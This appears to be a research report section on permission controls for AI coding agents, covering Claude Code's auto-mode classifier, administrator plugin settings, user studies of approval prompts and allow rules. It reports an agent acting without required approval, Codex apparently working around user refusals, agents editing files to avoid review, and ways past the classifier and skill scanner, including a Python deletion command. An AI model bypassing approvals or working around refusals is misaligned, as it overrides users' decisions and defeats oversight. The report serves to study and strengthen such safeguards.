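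Restricted mode suits the ticket that arrives at three in the morning. The assistant could check which files were on the full disk, but it could not delete any unless someone had written an allow rule for that command. The team would have to decide in advance exactly which deletions were acceptable, or the work would wait until morning. Docker describes permissions as a guard against accidents, not as isolation, and recommends its sandbox for agents that the user doesn't trust.

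In terminal sessions, Claude Code also lets a project's settings choose the starting permission mode, overriding the user's own settings file. A project can choose acceptEdits, which lets the model edit files and run commands such as *rm*, which deletes files, within the working folder, usually without a prompt. Conversations in the VS Code editor don't take their starting mode from project settings.

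A project can't directly select automated review or the mode that bypasses permission checks, but Anthropic's documentation is unclear about what happens if a project tries to select automated review. Claude Code ignores the project's value and skips the user's personal setting, using the built-in default, which is now automated review in most interactive sessions. Someone who had chosen to approve actions manually could apparently lose that choice by opening the project. However, a troubleshooting note in the same documentation describes a session with this project setting starting in Manual mode. Only a test of a particular version would show which happens.

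### What an administrator can impose

In the third-party edition of Claude Desktop, an administrator can deploy an MCP server to every device. The server appears in each user's list of connectors, and users can't remove it. The administrator can set each of its tools to allow, ask or blocked. In Anthropic's example, employees can search freely on an internal search server but can't use the tool that deletes documents. An administrator can therefore enable a server without granting all its tools, whereas many simpler consent screens combine the two decisions.

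Plugins from an organisation's marketplace have three possible settings. By default, a plugin is available and each user decides whether to install it. With automatic installation, a plugin arrives on every device, but users can remove it. If a plugin is required, users can neither remove nor disable it. The first setting is individual opt-in, the second is default-on, and the third lets one administrator decide for everyone.

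Anthropic generally requires administrators to specify an exact git commit or a cryptographic hash, which changes if the file changes, for a marketplace whose plugins install automatically. This prevents a plugin's author from later replacing what the administrator reviewed. The rule is looser for a marketplace on the server that already supplies the organisation's configuration or model access. That server can mark individual plugins for automatic installation, and devices will then pick up new versions without any change to the central configuration. Anthropic justifies this by noting that the server already holds the deployment's settings and credentials, but anyone who took control of it could send new code to every device.

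Users can add their own plugins unless an administrator prevents it. Claude Desktop first shows a warning that the plugin may run code on the device, and the user must confirm to continue. It doesn't save the answer, so the warning reappears whenever the user installs, uploads or turns on such a plugin. No warning appears when a plugin updates or comes from the organisation. Users therefore consent to the plugins they choose, while an administrator's choice can replace their consent for the rest.

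By default, users can add local MCP servers, which run on their own devices, but can't add remote ones through the app's settings. The reverse would better protect users' files, but an administrator may worry more about company data going to an outside service, which the restriction on remote servers addresses. The restriction is partial because plugins that users install can include remote servers. Administrators can limit these to an approved list.

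Requiring a plugin covers its installation but doesn't force its hooks to run, which matters to anyone relying on the plugin for security. For example, an organisation might require a plugin with a hook that logs every prompt. In a local coding session, the user can switch off the plugin's hooks with a personal setting, and a project's settings can do the same. To make a hook compulsory, the administrator has to put it in Claude Code's managed settings, which are separate from the plugin.

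Anthropic also offers a scanner for skills that users create or upload, though it is in beta and off by default. A model reads the skill and looks for signs of malice, such as sending data to an outside address. If the skill fails, neither the user nor an administrator can approve it. The scanner doesn't check plugins or the skills inside them, and it skips some files because of their names, so it wouldn't read a script called *logo.png*. The scanner adds a check when a skill is enabled, but an attacker who knows these exclusions can avoid it.

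### Automated review becomes the default

Until mid-2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative on 24 March, initially as a preview for the Team plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews proposed actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or outside the user's request. The mode became generally available on 10 July, but users still had to select it.

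Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or administrator had set another default. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider would still have to opt in, which Anthropic said would give administrators time to review the change. It also cited its own tests, in which automated review caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

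The enterprise exception was temporary. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that enterprise administrators would receive an email before it reached them. By 24 November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283. Enterprise administrators who did not want auto mode now had to opt out of it.

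Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including non-interactive runs and sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A user who has already chosen another mode generally keeps it, although Claude Code may ask once whether to switch. An administrator can set a different default or disable auto mode for the organisation. The first time a session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation, but the user doesn't have to agree to anything.

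Auto mode keeps parts of the older rule system. Deny rules still block actions, and ask rules still produce prompts. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Claude Code sets aside rules broad enough to permit any program, such as one that allows every Python command. If the review service returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

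The reviewing model treats the working folder and any remote repositories configured before the session began as trusted. It treats other destinations as external until someone adds them to the trusted list. By default, it blocks commands that download and immediately execute code, which could stop the malicious server command from the first section if the agent tried to run it in a shell. If the same command were in a server's startup configuration, the user's approval of that server would be the more relevant check.

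Auto mode removes most approval prompts, but project servers still need consent before Claude Code enables them. That consent matters more in auto mode, because fewer people will look at what the servers do afterwards.

It is also unclear whether auto mode satisfies the Model Context Protocol's rule of explicit consent before any tool call. A user who deliberately selects auto mode has arguably consented to a class of later calls, but the argument is weaker for someone who only saw a notice and kept working. The same question arises for Docker's read-only tools and a skill's allowed-tools list, which also let calls run without individual approval.

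Automated review doesn't replace a sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has one setting for approving actions, the approval policy, and another for limiting what they can reach, the sandbox mode. Claude Code also lets users combine a permission mode with a sandbox. A team could reasonably choose few prompts inside a tight sandbox, where a bad command can do little damage. Few prompts without a sandbox would be much riskier, even though the user's experience might be almost identical.

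### Testing the permission screens

Documentation describes what a vendor intends, so Michael and Roesner tested the permission controls of five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat mode, its browser-controlling agent mode, and Codex. Using new accounts and clean environments, they gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then tried the same tasks under each permission setting. Finally, they revoked the permission and checked whether the agent still had access.

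The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. The researchers selected "needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. No setting guaranteed that users would be asked every time, and the only stricter one blocked the tool entirely.

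An email draft is fairly harmless, and the user had asked for it, so a model may have been right to treat the request as permission. The problem is that, according to the label, a person would decide, but the software sometimes decided automatically without telling the user. The user could not have learned this from the settings screen.

The researchers found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old one stayed in the history and regained its access if the user reopened it. This contradicted the app's warning, which indicated that starting a new task would remove the permission. The only permanent ways they found to revoke it were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

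In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers could not turn the prompts off or approve actions in advance. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser for which they could set no permissions. It could open Gmail there without the permission it needed in chat mode, so refusing a Gmail connection restricted ChatGPT less than a user might expect.

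Codex was more transparent about automated review. It asked the user for approval by default and offered review by a model as a clearly labelled opt-in setting. But the setting covered every tool in the session, so a user could not, for example, let a model review file edits while personally approving each email.

These observations cover a few tasks on five closed-source products. The walkthrough took place before Claude Code's August change, and vendors may have fixed some of the problems since. The results still show that software can behave differently from its documented settings, which is a reason to treat the entries in the table above as claims about design. The documentation also doesn't record which settings people choose. Anthropic's figures indicate that many Claude Code users had loosened their settings well before the default changed.

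Academic proposals don't yet fill the gap for shared deployments. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users set permissions for agents. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. Only one, GuardAgent, addressed the possibility of a malicious user among several people sharing a system, the most important case when those people don't trust one another.

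## Controlled experiments on approval prompts

A permission request prevents harm only if people sometimes refuse it. Measuring refusals requires an experiment in which researchers plant a request that people should refuse and count how many accept it. People stopped about one in seven planted actions in one of the two main experiments on agents and more than half in the other.

### What Android users did with a list of permissions

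The best-known early evidence is observational and comes from phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. The researchers introduced themselves only as computer science students, so that participants would not read security warnings just to please them.

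In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. Four of the 24 people in the coffee shop (17%) looked. Ten knew that the permissions list existed but skipped it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who skipped it volunteered that they used to look but had stopped.

Understanding was worse. When the survey asked people what three permissions would let an app do, only eight of 302 (about 3%) got all three right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers contained something correct. But only nine of the 25 people interviewed could tell whether an app they already used could send text messages, which was no better than guessing. To work out that an app couldn't send texts, they would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for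 texting. People reading an extension's permission list have the same difficulty working out what the extension can't do.

More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could give details. Just two had looked at permissions, understood them reasonably well and cancelled an installation. The study had no comparison group that saw no list, so it can't measure how many bad apps the screen kept off phones. Felt and colleagues suggested that a small expert minority might still protect everyone else by writing reviews. On a shared agent, an attentive colleague can protect the others only if she hears about an extension before one of them enables it for everyone.

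### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested approval prompts much more directly in 2026, before it made automated review the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

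The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 (89%). Automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that it had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have stopped only six more commands than automated review alone, although people who saw fewer prompts might have read them more carefully.

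Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five in every six dangerous commands even early on. People might still approve most dangerous commands on a platform that showed them only a handful of prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report how the experimenters chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as having clicked through quickly from the start.

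Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models what happens if users' attention declines, and concludes that a guard which refers more actions to a person can be less safe. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the ninetieth is dangerous. If the platform asks about every action, a tired user catches the dangerous one about 5% of the time. If it asks about only ten, with an 80% chance of including the dangerous one, a fresh user catches it about 14% of the time (0.8 × 17%). Turan's results come from modelling, without human participants. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists the decline in attention over a session as a hypothesis for others to test.

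The testers' poor score may exaggerate how careless people are at work. None of their own files or projects were at risk, and a tester in a disposable environment could reasonably conclude that a destructive command would hurt nobody. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual.

Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% could mean that about a seventh of people are reliably careful, or that everyone is careful about a seventh of the time. Sending all of a team's prompts to a careful member could help only in the first case.

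Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the model refused in this study. That figure matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The gap of 800 to six is too large to be due to chance, but Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that won, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users chose their own mode, those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

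### How automated review decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code handles it like this:

1. It immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has already set.
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits through version control.
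3. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, to a classifier. This is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, along with instructions on what to block. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier tool calls.
4. The classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
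5. If the first verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user has authorised.
6. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. In a non-interactive run, repeated blocks end the process, because nobody is there to ask.

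Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could lead it to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Suppose one of the twenty teammates asks the assistant to clear old logs, and the assistant reads a customer's ticket that names the billing folder. The classifier would receive the teammate's request and the deletion command but not the ticket, so hidden instructions in the ticket could not influence it directly. However, it also could not check where the folder's name came from. If the extension passed tickets to the agent as user messages, the classifier would treat the customer's words as the user's, and hidden instructions in the ticket could influence it directly.

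The second stage corrects most of the first stage's wrongful blocks, but it also releases some actions that the first stage rightly stopped. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. Because that sample is small, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

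In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledged in March that switching to automated review was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully, though the tester study suggests that few people do.

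Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

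Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Automated review explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with permission checks switched off. The same test found a larger difference for Codex, whose Auto-review covers actions that cross the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With Auto-review on, 5.83% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access.

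### Requests that leave their limits unstated

The planted commands in Anthropic's tester study were clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes involve an ordinary command applied to the wrong target, such as one that deletes a colleague's files along with the user's own. Automated review has done much worse on these mistakes.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as requests to cancel jobs or delete old files without specifying which ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. One cause was the exemption for project files in the second step above. When the expected command was missing, agents often edited a file to get the same result, and the classifier never received the edit. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier allowed 70.3% of those that exceeded the intended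 scope and blocked 31.9% of those that stayed within it.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November to test newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. The study found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could distinguish out-of-scope actions from permitted ones.

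The reviewers often lacked the information they needed to recognize out-of-scope actions. For 132 of the 143 such actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The benchmark counted deleting anyone else's files as an error, though nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about that restriction.

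The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and component. On the same recorded actions, the reviewer's misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code, and its wrongful blocks fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences in place, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

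The table compares the results for Claude Code. The tests used different versions and different kinds of action, so the results don't show a trend over time.

| Test of automated review in Claude Code | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's ordinary tool calls, March 2026 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's authorisation, March 2026 | 17% | Not measured |
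| Clearly dangerous planted commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only, April 2026 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous requests, November 2026 | 42–67% | 37–42% |
| The November actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The 42–67% range comes from three runs on the same 24 actions, in which the reviewer missed 10, 13 and 16. A person who sees a command blocked once could therefore be wrong to conclude that it will always be blocked.

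In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer still approved 16 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that the action was reversible or small. The sentences stating the limits also came from the benchmark's answers, so each was complete and correct. An administrator writing limits for a real extension would leave some out.

Neither study tested people on the same ambiguous tasks. The person who made the request would have an advantage because she knows whose files she meant, but a colleague answering the prompt on a shared assistant might have no more information than the model.

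### When people write the rules themselves

Standing rules let people state such limits in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with people outside the software industry. The analysis covered 113 US residents who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 11 were part of the assigned task. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly about the trip.

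One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model ran eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
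|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model runs some actions, person decides the rest | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over such a short day.

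This is because most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of them, or two-thirds. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked the two overreach actions without blocking anything useful, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

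It is harder to explain why they then approved so much. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the same overreach. Selection could explain part of the difference, because anyone who chose "never" had already removed some likely refusals from the prompts. But it can't explain the overall result, in which 60% of overreach went ahead even after counting the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set some rules, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

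Approving overreach isn't always a mistake either. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport, and many may have been glad of the offer. But even without the airport call, people asked to approve every action still had a lower approval rate (32%) than those with standing rules (61%). Before the simulation, participants had also said how an assistant should handle similar actions, yet they approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for which their earlier answer had been "never".

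Assignment to the groups was not fully random. Yan randomly assigned the first participants to the three designs, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller. Among the first participants, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, so the later recruits did not cause the result. But this comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules, and its confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points.

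The model in the second group also differed from the one in Claude Code. It could allow an action or send it to the participant, but not block it, and it sent all seven overreach actions to the participant. The experiment therefore tested whether people judge better when a model filters out harmless prompts. They didn't, blocking 54% of the overreach actions when filtering left ten prompts and 60% when they saw all eighteen. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions.

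Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of planted commands. Yan described each action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, in plain language, whereas the testers had to recognise a dangerous shell command among many routine ones. The participants and the stakes also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the wording. Varying the wording within a single experiment would be promising.

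### Predicting what a user would share

A platform could also learn from a person's past answers and stop asking. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people online and gave them short scenarios in which an imaginary assistant asked to share their data with a tool. Participants could always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant asked for some data it didn't need.

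Participants tended to share too much. 97% of them granted access to unnecessary data at least once. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time.

The researchers then built a system to predict each person's permanent choices. It combined a language model, which received the person's earlier answers, with a method that finds people who have answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of choices correctly, and 94.4% in the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. With no history for the person, accuracy was 66.9%.

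About 69% of the choices in the test data were to share, so a program that always shared would have been right slightly more often than the system with no history. That program would also have granted every request that people had refused. With a full history, the system wrongly granted 15.2% of those requests, which is far fewer but still a high error rate for passwords or bank details.

The test left out every case in which someone wanted the assistant to ask again, and those cases may be the hardest to predict. The system is also designed to reproduce what people choose, so it would learn to overshare from people who overshare. On a shared assistant, it would also need to identify whose data was at risk.

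### What an experiment on installing extensions would need

All these experiments on agents concern actions or access to data. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to extensions because it studied consent to MCP tool calls, with 16 participants, but here too the participants made decisions about tools that were already in place. No published experiment appears to have tested consent at the moment someone adds an extension to an agent. The nearest evidence is the Android study, which is fourteen years old and had no control group.

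Wu and colleagues think installation is usually a poor time to ask for permission, but they make an exception for connecting accounts. Shell access may deserve an exception too, since the user can decide at installation whether an extension should have it at all. An experiment could test whether people would decide well.

Such an experiment could give teams a shared assistant and two versions of the ticket extension. One version would be able to delete only old logs, and the other would require unrestricted shell access for the same job. For some teams the extension would already be on, for others any member could enable it for everyone, and for the rest only an administrator could. Within each arrangement, the researchers could vary whether the consent screen shows a list of permissions, the exact startup command or a preview of what the extension would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval*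 offers the hypothesis that previews lead to better decisions as well as more confidence.

The main measures would be how many teams enabled the dangerous version and how many enabled the safe one. Researchers would need both, because a screen that deterred people from enabling any extension would score well on the first measure alone. They should also count how many people each decision exposed, and check whether anyone noticed when a later update requested more access. To give participants something to lose, part of their payment could depend on files that the dangerous version would delete.

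The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 14% of people refuse the dangerous version, about the same as in Anthropic's study, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 24% with a better screen. They would need about 240 people per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, if everyone decided independently. But colleagues influence one another, so the researchers would have to assign whole teams to a screen. This multiplies the number of people needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers. For teams of twenty and a modest ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each screen would need about 24 teams.

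## Usage data, interviews and surveys

Experiments measure how people answer approval prompts, but many developers choose not to see them. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Usage data like this comes from people's own projects, where a mistake would have real consequences for them. But it can't be used to identify which approvals were mistakes, because nobody planted requests that people ought to refuse.

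### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. They approved only 61% of plans, the outlines of proposed work that Claude can present before starting. In March, Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts, and it has not explained the difference.

Anthropic takes Claude Code users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may be right, but a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, described by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed approval to go beyond the sandbox, and Codex's automated reviewer approved 713 of them (99%). Claude Code's users refused slightly more often, but the two products ask about different actions, so this doesn't show that people are stricter reviewers. The comparison does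 show that the approval rate alone is weak evidence about safety, and that it matters more which 3% of requests people refuse.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People clearly reject some requests, and plans have the advantage of being in ordinary language. But a user can reject a plan because its design is poor, whereas a shell command is often one step in work the user has already agreed to, so equally attentive users would probably refuse fewer commands than plans.

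### Rules that stop the prompts

The settings that people choose are more revealing, because a single choice can remove hundreds of later prompts. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code, the first of them for June 2026:

| What users had done | Share | What the figure combines |
|---|---|---|
| Written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users | Narrow and very broad rules |
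| Bypassed prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users | One remembered command and no checks at all |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions | Occasional and heavy users |

Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice", such as one allowing every Python command. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, 48% of active command-line users had a very broad rule, which is almost everyone who wrote any rule; in the second, about 24% did.

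OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with *python* outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex in its unrestricted "yolo" mode. These users work at an AI company, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

People also loosen their settings as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be partly true, but the most common reason for interrupting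 was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or excessive (17%). Stepping in also can't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent. People who dislike prompts may also be overrepresented among those who reach 750 sessions.

### Why "allow python" is close to unlimited shell access

Suppose the support engineer writes her log-cleaning script in Python. The assistant asks before each run, and after the tenth prompt she adds a rule allowing any command that begins with *python*. She is thinking of one script, but the rule also matches this:

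`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/srv/billing')"`

This deletes the billing folder without using her script or the usual delete command, *rm*. Python can also start other programs, so a command beginning with *python* can do nearly anything the shell can. A rule that blocks *rm* would not help, because it only checks the text of the command. Allowing only her own script would be much safer, provided the agent can't edit the script.

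The rule also applies to the shell tool in general, not just to the extension she wrote it for. If a colleague later adds a chart-drawing skill that contains a Python script, the assistant can run that script without asking for permission, because the old rule already covers it. An MCP server's tools have their own names and rules, but text that a server returns could still lead the model to call the shell, where the Python rule would apply.

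When a shared assistant has one settings file, a broad rule added by one person would apply to everyone. Suppose each of the twenty teammates can change that file and has a 24% chance of adding such a rule, using the lower reading of Anthropic's figures. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. A team that wants permission prompts to work as a check would therefore have to restrict who can write rules.

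Auto mode suspends broad rules, although Anthropic acknowledges that its list of them is incomplete. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode, which could surprise the most careful users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure to verify each tool call by hand. Anyone who did this with an old rule allowing Python commands would get neither a prompt nor an automated review for those commands.

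A strict default protects people less than its documentation suggests if they switch it off. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of sessions started without prompts. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, as in the tester study, then asking by default would stop about 10% of them across all sessions (0.75 × 13.6%). This rough estimate combines data from two different groups of people and assumes that dangerous commands are equally common with and without prompts. Broad allow rules would reduce it further.

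### Limits written as instructions

Some developers want to limit their agents but write the limits in prose. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which contain a project's standing instructions to Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in the files and compared each with the product's documented controls. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them, depending on how close the match had to be.

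For example, Claude Code can enforce a ban on the command that publishes a software package, but a ban on logging customer secrets depends on the model's judgment of what counts as a secret. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file, with no indication of which one the software can enforce. Yan's method found only about two-thirds of the eligible security rules, so the percentages apply only to the rules it found. The study measured whether a suitable control existed, not whether anyone had turned it on.

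*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission limits in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) in public repositories, compared with 33% of the files that automate builds and tests on GitHub. The search software was fragile, and developers may keep other limits in private settings. Still, a team that adopts an extension from a public project probably won't find permission limits in that project.

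### What developers say they do

Researchers have also used interviews and surveys to learn why people approve permission requests, since usage logs don't record their reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey with 115 responses, 107 of which covered permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar.

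Respondents probably overstated how careful they were. In another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the 48% who said they read the requests carefully. The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it may also overrepresent people with strong views about agents.

In the survey, 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant administrator rights. A broad allow rule can expose sensitive data without the user noticing, since a rule that lets an agent run any Python program to draw charts also lets it run one that reads saved passwords. The survey didn't cover respondents' actual settings, so it can't show how many had already granted access they said they would never grant.

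One interviewee turned down several permission requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking but continued with the task. The interviewee felt that Codex had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether its new approach respected them. Continuing after a refusal might be harmless, because agents often find an acceptable alternative. But if a user refuses to let an agent use an extension's delete tool, the agent might delete the files through the shell instead.

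*From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily take the same care when approving actions. In its survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

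The highest share, 36%, was for accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools, and the lowest, 21%, was for reading secrets and other sensitive files. This order is worrying because many extensions work through those connections. To leak a secret, an extension has to both read it and send it out, and developers were least likely to look closely at actions that could let it send data.

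Warning people about the risks may not help much. Of the developers surveyed who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something the survey didn't measure, such as the type of work, could explain both the awareness and the lack of close review. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can also be sensible. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because they were completed suspiciously fast, and some unreliable answers may remain.

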